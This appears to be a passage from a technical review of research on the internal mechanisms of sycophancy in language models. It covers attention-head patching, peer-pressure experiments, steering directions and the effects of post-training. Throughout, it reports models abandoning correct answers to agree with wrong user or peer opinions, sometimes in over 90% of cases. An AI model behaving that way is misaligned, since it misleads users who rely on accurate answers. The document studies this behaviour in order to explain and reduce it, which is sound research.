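If adding any description changes the vector more than the choice of description does, the three expertise averages must lie close together, opposite the bare opinion. A smaller difference between them could still affect the answer. For example, Wang and colleagues report that their third-person prompts also cluster together regardless of expertise, yet Llama's agreement on these prompts differed by 11 points between beginners and experts.

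Joswin and colleagues found differences between ranks at the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one. In Gemma-2-9B, the physician's hint shifted the last token's vector by an average of 61.2, compared with 40.6 to 44.7 for the other three. The direction of the shift also differed, with a cosine similarity of 0.57 to the shift from the first-year student's hint. But retrieval has already begun at this layer, and the physician's hint flips many more answers, so much of the difference may come from the changed answers.

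Attempts to isolate a general authority signal have also produced conflicting results. Mammen and colleagues took the average difference between answers written in a professor's style and a high-schooler's, and report that subtracting it made models more accurate when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. Joswin and colleagues later found that average differences between hints from high- and low-ranking people had almost no effect. Style and titles may not share a representation, or subtracting the style difference may work for reasons unrelated to authority.

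Nguyen and colleagues report the largest reduction in agreement, from 96.1% to 25.1% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They found the five tokens that contributed most to each sycophantic answer, replaced them with padding, measured how the last token's vector changed, and added the average change to the model's activations. However, four of the five models ended between 24% and 26% in their best settings, close to the 25% expected from a model that ignored the expert and guessed among four options. The steering may have damaged the models' ability to answer rather than removed their deference. Measuring accuracy after steering would distinguish the two.

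Their analysis of individual tokens is more useful. It uses integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the real prompt and adds up each token's influence on the answer's score along the way. In four of the five models, all but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the expert's claim had more influence relative to the biography when the model agreed than when it resisted.

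Credentials could still be important even if the claim has a large share. The claim contains the letter that the model outputs, so a high score there is unsurprising. The biography may change how much weight the claim receives, in which case much of the biography's influence would pass through the claim. The opinion heads are a natural place to look for this effect. Patching them between a student's hint and a physician's hint, with the named option unchanged, would test whether rank strengthens the signal they carry.

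### Simulated peers

Several sources are more persuasive than one. When Nguyen and colleagues used two experts instead of one, agreement in Qwen3-8B rose from 57–63% to 71–77%. Kumarappan and Mujoo studied this in more detail by placing other models' arguments for a wrong answer in messages with different roles. Assistant-tuned models receive text with markers that identify its source as the user, the model's own earlier replies (the assistant role) or an external tool.

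The table shows how often three peers moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the promoted answer, in percent. In the last column, one of the three argues for the correct answer instead.

| Message role | Strong arguments | Deliberately weak arguments | One peer dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 75.75 | 30.25 | 5.25 |
| Assistant | 97.75 | 93.00 | 24.50 |
| Tool | 98.00 | 99.75 | 44.25 |

The quality of the arguments had a large effect in user messages but hardly any in the other two roles. Most of the effect in user messages came from the closing statement that everyone agreed. Without that line, three unnamed perspectives changed 35.75% of answers, fewer than the 44% changed by a single insistent user. Adding "All three perspectives agree" raised the figure to 81%, and naming the peers did not raise it further.

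With four peers, the message role also affected how much agreement was needed to change the model's answer. When three of the four supported the wrong answer, the model changed its answer on 12.75% of questions if their views appeared in a user message and on 60.25% if they appeared in an assistant message. When all four did, the rates were 80.25% and 97.5%. Juries of five and six gave similar patterns. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the model responds to unanimity in user messages and to a majority in assistant messages.

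For user messages, the evidence that unanimity matters is weaker than it looks. Three peers who backed a wrong answer changed 75.75% of the model's answers when unopposed, but only 12.75% when a fourth peer supported the correct answer. The drop may come from the broken consensus or from the model seeing the correct answer named. Having the fourth peer back a different wrong answer would distinguish these explanations, because it would break the consensus without supporting the correct answer.

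Kumarappan and Mujoo also argue that all these forms of peer pressure use one mechanism in layers 14 to 18, which the message role makes easier or harder to trigger. They cite the finding that restoring patches had a substantial effect in user messages only when peers were nearly unanimous, whereas a majority was enough in assistant messages. This pattern would occur with one mechanism or several, because a patch can restore the correct answer only where the pressure has reduced its probability.

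Layers are too coarse a test, because layers 14 to 18 in Llama contain 160 attention heads, and separate groups of heads could carry pressure from users, peers and tools. The sparse autoencoder gives some evidence of both shared and separate components. The features that fell were common to all the strong forms of pressure, but some that rose did so only with named peers, or only with the assistant and tool roles. When Kumarappan and Mujoo tested these rising features on short artificial prompts, however, only one of five named-peer features and three of five role features responded as expected.

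### Separable kinds of sycophancy

Two studies instead look for internal differences between kinds of sycophancy. Such differences are easy to overinterpret. For example, a probe can detect from an opinion head's output whether the user endorsed (B) or (C), even though the same head carries both opinions. Showing that two forms of pressure have different mechanisms requires finding components that affect one form and not the other.

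Vennemeyer and colleagues come closer to this with steering, which changed sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise largely independently. They also found that in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had little similarity to either at any layer.

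The early similarity suggests a general signal for agreeing with the user. The later split could mean that the two kinds of agreement acquire separate mechanisms, but a simpler account also works. As a simplification, suppose that the model represents agreement with the user by a vector *a* and the truth of the reply by a vector *t* at right angles to it. Sycophantic agreement is agreement with a false reply, and genuine agreement is agreement with a true one, so

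$$w_{\text{syc}} \approx a - t, \qquad w_{\text{gen}} \approx a + t, \qquad \cos(w_{\text{syc}}, w_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert t\rVert^2}$$

The similarity is 0.99 when *t* is about 7% as long as *a*, and 0.07 when *t* is about 93% as long. The observed split would therefore occur if the agreement signal stayed the same and the model computed whether the reply was true.

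This account also predicts selective steering. When the user is wrong, adding *a* − *t* pushes the model both to agree and to say something false, and the same reply does both. When the user is right, agreeing means saying something true, so the two parts oppose each other and genuine agreement changes little. Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only that their results rule out a single process behind all three behaviours, and the results support that. Comparing $w_{\text{gen}} - w_{\text{syc}}$ with a truth direction from statements that involve no user would test whether a separate mechanism is needed to explain sycophantic agreement.

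The effects are also less separate outside the main experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering praise changed the rate of praise by 38.75 points on average, but also changed one of the two kinds of agreement by 7.89 points. On a benchmark of longer conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two kinds of steering had similar effects on the number of times Qwen changed its position, increasing it by 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

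Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by motive. They gave a Gemma-2 model 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral system prompt and with three others describing a character who agrees out of warmth, one who seeks approval, and one who avoids conflict. Probes identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a classifier that saw only the replies was right 57.8% of the time.

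Layer 14 was the first that Jain and colleagues examined, so the distinction may appear much earlier. The probes may also have detected differences in the wording of the system prompts. As a check, they removed the characters and used situations designed to provoke each motive, and probes at layer 18 still reached 96.7%. But those situations also differ in wording. Better evidence comes from training a probe on one kind of prompt and testing it on the other, which gave 81.7% at layer 22 after a correction for the average difference between the two kinds.

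The interventions give little support to three separate mechanisms. Adding the directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from runs with the characters had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer, so the model does not depend on them. The abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry", but the detailed findings describe a largely shared set of heads, with specialized heads only for warmth.

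## Whether post-training creates the mechanism

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. Developers tune assistants on human judgements of which of two replies is better, and if the judges prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. The main support for this explanation came from Sharma and colleagues in 2023. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma's team found that people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, often favoured well-written sycophantic replies. Later researchers repeated the explanation but rarely checked whether models were already sycophantic before being tuned on human judgements.

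A base model is trained only to predict the next token. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model through post-training, which usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training then uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to predict the preferences and supplies a reward for training the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. If preference training creates the mechanism, base models should lack it.

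### The same heads before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues repeated their head-by-head patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The base version has the same architecture and tokenizer as the instruction-tuned version, so each head has an exact counterpart.

Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" in the prompts with "The answer is (B)" because a base model has no chat format and has not learned that "I" means the user. They used the same wording for the tuned model but kept its chat format.

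| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and tuned effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Post-training leaves the late heads, which retrieve the answer, almost unchanged. Most of the early heads that carry the opinion already do so in the base model, but post-training more than doubles the effect of the strongest ones.

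Part of that doubling could be a selection effect, since Chen and colleagues picked the ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model. The slope and correlation cover all the early heads and provide a check. In a simple regression,

$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}}$$

where *r* is the correlation and σ the spread of the heads' effects. For the early heads, the ratio of the spreads is 1.33 / 0.68, or about 2.0. For the late heads it is about 1.05. The early heads' effects are therefore about twice as widely spread in the tuned model, which selection cannot explain.

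But these effects are shares of the opinion's total effect, and Chen and colleagues computed them only on questions usable for both versions. The result shows that a larger share of the opinion's effect depends on these heads after tuning. It doesn't show that the total effect grew or that the tuned model changes its answer to match the opinion more often. The base model may spread the same influence over more heads.

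The altered wording also limits the comparison because nobody holds an opinion in the base model's prompt. The text asserts an answer and then begins the same assertion again, so repeating the letter is a sensible prediction. The seven shared heads suggest that most of the opinion heads begin by registering a stated answer, regardless of who stated it. Some of their later growth may come from the chat format, which only the tuned model had. Running the tuned model without that format would show how much of the growth depends on it.

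### Base models under peer pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using simulated peers who all argued for a wrong answer. The peers were named, anonymous, or presented as the model's own earlier replies. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base version moved to the wrong answer at least as often as the tuned one. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from pretraining and that post-training partly mitigates it.

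Qwen is the clearest case. When the arguments appeared as the model's own replies, the rate fell from 92.0% in the base version to 37.9% in the tuned version. With named peers, it was 4.8% in both. The two exceptions were in Mistral, where the base version still moved on 58% of questions with named peers and 96% when the arguments appeared as its own replies.

The count depends on how one matches the questions. The figure of 10 uses only questions on which both versions gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8. Scoring each version on all the questions where it alone passed that threshold gives 8 of 12, based on the published rates.

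Gemma's three comparisons are also less reliable than they look. The study's usual measure depends only on whether the last token's vector is closer to the average for the promoted letter or the correct one, so a vector with no information about either would count as moved toward the promoted letter about half the time. Base Gemma's rates were 56.5%, 50.0% and 56.9%. If the study used the same measure there, these rates could reflect a lack of information as much as agreement.

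None of the 12 comparisons involves a single user's opinion. A base model is also unlikely to treat the arguments as pressure, since it has not learned to play an assistant who should correct mistakes. It simply continues a document in which several speakers give the same answer.

The evidence only partly supports the paper's claim that the mechanism is "pretrained". In Llama, the logit lens shows the wrong answer taking the lead at layers 17 to 18 in the base model and at layer 17 in the tuned model. In Mistral, the two versions differ by at most two layers. These results are consistent with the retrieval heads being unchanged, but they do not show how the peers' answer reaches the last token. The patching experiments that located the damage at layers 14 to 18 used tuned models.

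### Amplification and mitigation

"Amplifies" and "mitigates" describe different quantities here. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the opinion's effect that depends on particular heads, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo measured how often the answer changes. The rate also depends on how far ahead the correct answer was to begin with, since an answer flips only if the push (the amount of the lead that the opinion removes) is at least as large as the lead. A head's own contribution is its share multiplied by the push. With invented numbers, both conclusions can hold for the same question:

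| | Lead without the opinion | Push | Share through one head | Contribution of that head | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Tuned | 5 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.48 | No |

Tuning has amplified the head's contribution and even the opinion's total effect, yet the tuned model keeps its answer because its lead grew more.

There is some evidence that leads do grow. The tuned version of Llama passed the 0.8 threshold on all 400 questions in the pool, while the base version passed on only 203. Matching the questions on that threshold doesn't remove the difference, because probabilities of 0.8 and 0.99 both pass. If only two answers were possible, these would correspond to leads of 1.4 and 4.6. Neither study reports the lead and the push separately for base and tuned models, so it is unclear whether the lead or the push accounts for the change in behaviour.

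Different stages of post-training could also have opposite effects on sycophancy. *How RLHF amplifies sycophancy* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that RLHF can strengthen a tendency already present in the base model. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite this result but reply that the full pipeline may still reduce the tendency. Comparing only the base model with the final model cannot separate these effects.

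### Sycophancy at each training stage

Yang and colleagues followed three models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Tülu 3 starts from the same Llama-3.1-8B base that Chen and colleagues studied.

They used three benchmarks. SycEval is the closest to sycophantic agreement. After the model correctly answers a mathematical or medical question, the user proposes a wrong answer, in some versions with claimed expertise, an argument or a fabricated citation. The opinion benchmark, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often the model sides with views in the user's biography, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers social behaviour such as validating the user's feelings. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses on the first two.

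| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

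On all three benchmarks, the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the models did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy.

This is fairly convincing for factual questions, because the base models had the highest SycEval scores of the four checkpoints. But the base models may also have changed correct answers because they were unreliable. The benchmark has no control in which the user asks again without proposing an answer, and each checkpoint starts from a different set of correct answers.

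For opinions, expressing one stage's score as a percentage of another's understates the later stages, since half of the score is neutral. In Tülu 3, preference training accounts for 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained from the base model to the end of that stage. In OLMo 3, the largest rise, 11.7 points, came during the next stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Preference training therefore adds to this kind of sycophancy in some models, but the sycophancy can arise without it, and it is not always the largest contributor.

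To connect the behaviour with training data, Yang and colleagues extracted a direction from each final model. They took 450 prompts containing a user's views and averaged the difference between the residual stream at the agreeing letter and at the disagreeing letter. The agreeing letter was A in half of the prompts and B in the other half, so that a preference for either letter would cancel out. They then steered each model much as Genadi and colleagues had, but added the direction at every token position of one layer. On 20 open-ended prompts, a shift of three standard deviations along the direction raised a judge's sycophancy score (out of 100) from 23 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. The same shift changed OLMo 3's score by less than one point, although the opposite shift lowered it by 11.

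In Tülu 3, steering affected multiple-choice answers most at layers 9 to 15, and the effect dropped sharply at layer 16. This would be consistent with a signal that acts before answer retrieval begins at layer 17. But Yang and colleagues found that a general push towards one answer letter dominated the multiple-choice results at the layers they selected, so the timing is weak evidence about opinions.

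Finally, they measured how strongly each training dataset activates the direction. SFT and preference data scored similarly on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT data. High-scoring examples tended to contain named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. Preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, as the usual explanation predicts. Models that had undergone preference training generated much of the SFT data, so human preferences could still have an indirect influence.

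### Retraining that makes a model less sycophantic

Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights and differs only in post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the top 72 heads that respond to false claims were still largely the same with and without a user's opinion, with 57 shared in the older model and 51 in the newer one.

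Pandey also removed the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones:

$$h' = h - (h^\top \hat d\,)\,\hat d$$

Removing the direction raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model, to about 49.5%, and by 27 points in the newer one, to about 30.5%. This nearly halved the gap between the models, so much of the newer model's resistance seems to depend on a signal that the older model also had but used less. The main doubt is whether removing the direction makes the model agree with wrong opinions in particular or say yes more often in general. If the effect is specific to wrong opinions, agreement with correct opinions should stay stable.

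Training can also increase sycophancy. It rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, a version tuned with DPO, while the rank correlation for head importance stayed at about 0.85. In an untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two tasks already shared 7 of their top 15 heads, compared with 0.7 expected by chance. The overlap therefore exists before post-training and doesn't vary with how sycophantic a model is.

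In a more controlled experiment, Pandey used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B against sycophancy. In the 1,000 training pairs, the preferred response corrected a wrong opinion or agreed with a right one, so a model could not do well by always disagreeing. A control condition used the same prompts with the preferences shuffled.

| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions, before | 28% | 52% |
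| Agreement with wrong opinions, after | 2% | 28% |
| Probe score, before | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score, after | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score, shuffled control | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Pandey again trained the probe on opinions and tested it on plain statements. The probe's score hardly changed, although agreement fell by 93% and 46%. The test set came from 50 trivia questions, so agreement probably fell from 14 cases to 1 and from 26 to 14. These counts are enough to show a real change, but not to measure its size precisely.

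An unchanged probe score means the information about errors is still there. The score doesn't measure how much the model uses that information, or the strength of the opinion signal, which largely cancels in the contrast between wrong and right opinions. The training could have weakened the opinion heads without affecting this probe. The training adjusted only the attention query and value matrices, which help determine which tokens the heads attend to and what they copy.

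### What retraining appears to change

Post-training changes answer retrieval less than any other part of the mechanism. The opinion signal also exists before post-training, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where tuning makes the answer depend more heavily on attention heads that already responded to a stated answer. This suggests that preference training doesn't create the mechanism, though it may still make some models more sycophantic.

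When retraining reduces sycophancy, the best-supported explanation is that it changes how later computation uses information the model already had. Removing the error direction in Llama-3.3-70B has a larger effect after retraining, which suggests that the reply depends more on that information. Retraining might also weaken the opinion signal, and this can't be ruled out because nobody has compared opinion heads before and after such training. In some cases, neither the signal nor the use of information may change, because a larger lead for the correct answer would lower the flip rate by itself.

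Tülu 3's checkpoints could be used to separate these possibilities, because their heads correspond one to one with those of Llama-3.1-8B. One could patch the opinion heads at every stage, using the same questions and wording, and report each head's effect in logits, its share, and the lead in the plain run. If the opinion signal has weakened, the heads should write less about the user's answer. If only its downstream use has changed, copying the heads' output from an earlier checkpoint should make little difference. If only the lead has grown, the opinion should lower the logit difference by as much as before, but the difference should cross zero on fewer questions.

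## How few components carry the effect and what a successful patch shows

The studies covered so far trace sycophantic agreement mostly to attention heads. *Belief Without Justification* (Noël, ICML 2026 workshop) traces it to a single MLP weight matrix. In ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the strongest direction of one such matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The edit failed in the eleventh, Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose compliance is spread over many directions. Noël had predicted this failure from the model's weights.

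In patching experiments, Kumarappan and Mujoo found no measurable MLP contribution in the layers where peer pressure takes effect, and Sun and colleagues found that MLP layers contributed much less than a few attention heads. Only attention heads can move information about the opinion to the last token, but an MLP layer could transform that information on the way. Such a layer would be a mediator, so patching its output should restore part of the correct answer's lead.

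### Changing a weight and patching an activation

A weight edit and a patch measure different things. Any weight matrix *W* can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered by strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and writes one pattern to the output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. In its simplest form, Noël's edit multiplies the largest strength, $\sigma_1$, by 1 + *α*, with *α* negative to weaken it. For an input *x*, the output changes by

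$$\alpha\,\sigma_1\,(v_1^\top x)\,u_1$$

A restoring patch on the matrix's output replaces its value in the opinion run, where the input is $x_1$, with its value in the plain run, where the input is $x_0$. Along the same direction, the output changes by

$$\sigma_1\,\big(v_1^\top x_0 - v_1^\top x_1\big)\,u_1$$

The edit depends on the input itself, while the patch depends only on how the input differs between the two runs. If the opinion leaves $v_1^\top x$ unchanged, patching this direction has no effect, but the edit still changes the output on every prompt.

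Suppose, with invented numbers, that opinion heads write a signal that lowers the correct answer's lead by 6, from +4 to −2. An earlier MLP layer determines how strongly later heads respond to anything in the prompt, and its output is the same with or without the opinion. Editing the layer to halve this responsiveness also halves the opinion's effect, so the lead falls only to +1 and the model answers correctly. The layer controls the size of the effect, but none of the effect passes through it. Similarly, a patient's age can change how well a drug works even though the drug doesn't change it. Social scientists call such a variable a moderator, and epidemiologists call it an effect modifier.

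The edits show that the matrix influences sycophancy, because the effect grows steadily with the size of the edit. Noël writes that they also establish causal mediation, but they would give the same result if the matrix were a moderator. The 18-point rise doesn't distinguish mediation from moderation either. If the neutral prompts contain no user opinion, the matrix has none to transmit, and the rise must come from a more general change in how the model chooses.

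The method for choosing the matrix is also consistent with the matrix being a moderator. In the companion paper *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël picks the layer using a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the weights alone, before testing any behaviour. A matrix's strongest direction is likely to affect many kinds of prompt, and large edits did damage other capabilities. Smaller edits can be harmless. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

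*A Few Bad Neurons*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, describes a method that selects the 3% of MLP neurons that best predict sycophancy and retrains only those. This training can reduce sycophancy by making the neurons counteract an opinion carried by other components. Similarly, a trained correction to the decision heads' keys does not necessarily undo the change that a persuasive passage made.

The patching evidence against MLP layers has gaps too. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested one MLP layer at a time, and only in layers 14 to 18. Sun and colleagues tested every layer, but also one at a time and only at the last token. Both searches could miss an effect spread thinly over several MLP layers, or an MLP layer that strengthens the mark on option (B) at the option's own tokens. For the last few steps before the answer, however, the evidence for attention is much stronger than the evidence for MLP layers.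 Patching a single layer's attention output restored up to 55 percentage points in Llama. Attention also carried the effect in Mistral-7B, the one model family where Noël's edit failed.

Patching Noël's chosen matrix would test whether it is a mediator or a moderator. If it is a mediator, copying its output from the plain run into the opinion run should restore much of the correct answer's lead. If it is a moderator, the patch should do little, while the weight edit should shrink the effect of the opinion heads without changing their outputs.

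### Four heads or twenty

Chen and colleagues describe the opinion heads as sparse, but the number varies by model. Patching four heads in Llama (0.7% of those up to the critical layer) cut agreement to 13.5%, while a similar reduction in Gemma took twenty (4.5%). Both groups are small, though patching twenty heads could disrupt more of the model's other behavior.

The agreement rate can also make a few heads look more important than they are. To reverse a flipped answer, a patch only has to bring the correct answer level with the user's. With the logit difference written as $\Delta$, the share of the opinion's effect that it must remove is

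$$\text{share needed} = \frac{-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

If the opinion moves the lead from +4 to −2, the patch must remove a third of the effect to reverse the flip. If it moves the lead from +4 to −0.5, the patch needs to remove only a ninth, which is about as much as a single typical opinion head in Llama carries. The fall to 13.5% therefore shows that four heads carry enough of the effect to reverse most flips, but patching them could still leave much of it in place. The joint patch's effect on the logit difference would better measure how much they carry.

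Counting heads is an imperfect way to count mechanisms. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that one function may be spread across several heads and that one head may take part in several functions. A regular pattern may appear only after the heads' outputs are added together in the residual stream. Gemma's twenty heads might all write parts of the same signal, in which case the mechanism would be spread over more heads than in Llama without being more complicated. Comparing the directions in which the twenty heads write would help test this.

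Pandey's work on the heads that respond to false claims also suggests that a few heads can have a large effect. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, one or two of the heads shared between sycophancy and truth judgements were enough to recover the model's usual rate of agreement. In Phi-4, path patches from the shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference between runs, while patches from other heads restored almost none of it.

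The effect seems to be much more concentrated in some models than in others, though the figures are hard to compare. On the sycophancy task, connections from the shared heads restored on average 4 times as much as those from other heads in Gemma-2-9B, 22 times as much in Mistral-7B and 2,248 times as much in Llama-3.3-70B. These ratios can become very large when the average for the other heads is near zero. Pandey also measured only the heads' direct effects on the output in Llama-3.3-70B, because tracing connections between heads would have taken too much computing power.

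### Redundancy and self-repair

At 70 billion parameters, the shared heads pass tests of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity. Patching them as a group restored the difference between the runs, while patching random heads did almost nothing. But replacing their outputs with averages, which removes whatever varies between prompts, had no clear effect on agreement, although it did in Mistral-7B. Pandey attributes the failed test to redundancy in larger models, where other components can do the same job.

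Redundancy can exist all the time, as when two heads both carry the opinion and either is enough. It can also arise only after an intervention. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Suppose that a head normally contributes *d* to the logit difference, and that backup heads add *c* once it is gone. Ablating the head then changes the logit difference by only

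$$d - c$$

If a head contributes *d* = 3 and its backups restore *c* = 2 when it is ablated, the head appears to contribute only 1. The backups may do nothing while the head is working, so ablating them alone may show no effect. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that scoring components by removing them one at a time is misleading for this reason. They instead search for backups by ablating components jointly.

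Sun and colleagues note that patching may also trigger compensation, through both self-repair and copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that other parts of the model have already promoted. Patching their two decision heads in Qwen3-4B one at a time was misleading, because the separate effects add up to only four-fifths of the joint effect.

Self-repair would make an intervention on opinion heads look weaker than it should, because backup heads would restore the user's opinion. It can't explain why ablating a single head raised Llama's accuracy by as much as 44 points when the prompt included the user's opinion. It might explain some of the agreement that remains after many heads have been patched, especially if some backup heads ranked low when heads were tested one at a time.

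The failed necessity test at 70 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that the shared heads are unimportant. It isn't evidence of redundancy either, because unimportant heads would produce the same null result. The successful group patch counts against the heads being unimportant. To demonstrate redundancy, researchers would have to find the backup components and show that removing them along with the shared heads changes the rate of agreement.

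At this scale, Pandey relies on removing a whole direction from the residual stream. This works no matter which heads wrote the direction, so it is robust to redundancy but less informative about individual components. The intervention can also be too blunt to isolate sycophancy. It raised Gemma-2-27B's agreement with wrong opinions from 10.5% to 100%, but a model that agreed with every opinion, right or wrong, would get the same score.

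### Whether scoring heads separately assumes independence

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CauSM*, published at ICLR, object that probing and path patching treat the outputs of attention heads as independent. A probe does read each head separately, but a patch doesn't assume independence, because later heads respond to the patched value. The result is the head's effect in a model whose parts interact, so it is a mistake to read a ranking of single-head effects as dividing the total effect among the heads.

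Their alternative is to fit weights for all the heads together. If *L* is the model's prediction error, *X* the text expressing the user's preference and $\bar X$ an altered version of that text, they choose the weights *W* to solve

$$\min_W \max_{\bar X}\; L(W, X) + \gamma\,\big|L(W, X) - L(W, \bar X)\big|$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second penalizes predictions that change when the stated preference changes; *γ* sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues then rank the heads by weight and adjust the activations of the highest-ranked heads along the direction in which they differ between *X* and $\bar X$.

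Fitting the weights jointly takes account of interactions, but a large weight doesn't show that a head carries the opinion. Training chooses weights that make the answer less sensitive to the user, and it could do this by using some heads to offset others. If two heads are interchangeable, it could also put most of the weight on either one. The weights are thus evidence about where to intervene, as with the edited MLP matrix. Patching groups of heads, as Chen and colleagues did, answers the objection more directly.

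### Starting from questions that always flip

Chen and colleagues kept only questions where the user's opinion changes the model's answer. Agreement therefore starts at 100% and can only fall, so any intervention that scrambled the model's answers would appear to reduce sycophancy.

However, scrambling can't explain the main result. A model that guessed among the four letters would still agree with the user 25% of the time, but patching the opinion heads reduced agreement below 25% in all three models. Guessing would also leave accuracy at 25% with or without an opinion, but ablating any single opinion head lowered plain accuracy by at most 6 points.

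The patching sample included only questions on which Llama flipped, which limits how far the result generalizes. These were 32.8% of the questions that passed the other screens. If patching four heads removed all but 13.5% of the flips and changed nothing else, the flip rate over all those questions would fall to about 4.4%. On the other 67.2%, the opinion heads may write a weaker signal, or they may write the same signal but fail to overcome a larger lead for the original answer. Ablating the heads could also introduce new errors on those questions.

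Any small disturbance can reverse a narrow flip, where the question is near the boundary, so a sample with many narrow flips makes every intervention look effective. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the most persuasive wrong option for each question, which gives the largest shift available. Reporting results separately for narrow and wide flips would show whether the problem persists.

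### Zeros and answer letters

Setting a head's output to zero also removes whatever the head writes on every prompt, and later layers may malfunction without it.

Pandey's results on Llama-3.3-70B suggest that the choice between zeroing heads and replacing their outputs with averages can matter. Zeroing the shared heads changed the logit difference far more than zeroing matched random heads, whereas replacing outputs with averages had no clear effect on agreement. Redundancy alone doesn't easily explain the contrast, since backups that compensate for an averaged output should also compensate for a zeroed one. Part of the effect of zeroing may come from removing what the heads write on every prompt. The two results aren't strictly comparable, however, because one is a change in logit difference and the other is a rate of agreement.

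The evidence for opinion heads is stronger because it doesn't depend on zeroing alone. Replacing their outputs with those from the plain run also removes most of the agreement. This patch still creates a combination that the model would never produce, because some heads have outputs computed without an opinion while the rest of the model responds to one. But each patched output is a value that the head actually took on the same question. Zeroing and patching have different weaknesses, so their similar results make it less likely that either weakness produced the effect.

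Answer letters are another possible confound. Yang and colleagues balanced the letters when they extracted their sycophancy direction, but steering along it still mostly pushed the models towards one letter. In a forced-choice test, a push towards A looks like sycophancy when the user favours A and like resistance when the user favours B.

This is a serious problem for directions found and tested only on lettered options. It is a smaller problem for the opinion heads, which had similar effects on trivia questions without letters. The retrieval heads also produce letters, but Chen and colleagues assign them that function.

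### Moving a computation to another prompt

A head passes all the usual tests if removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its output repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether such a head's activation also carries a computation that works in another prompt. For example, if the activation encodes "add these", copying it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

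Quirke studied heads for arithmetic, comparison, digit properties, dates, and clock times in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but did not test sycophancy. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations.

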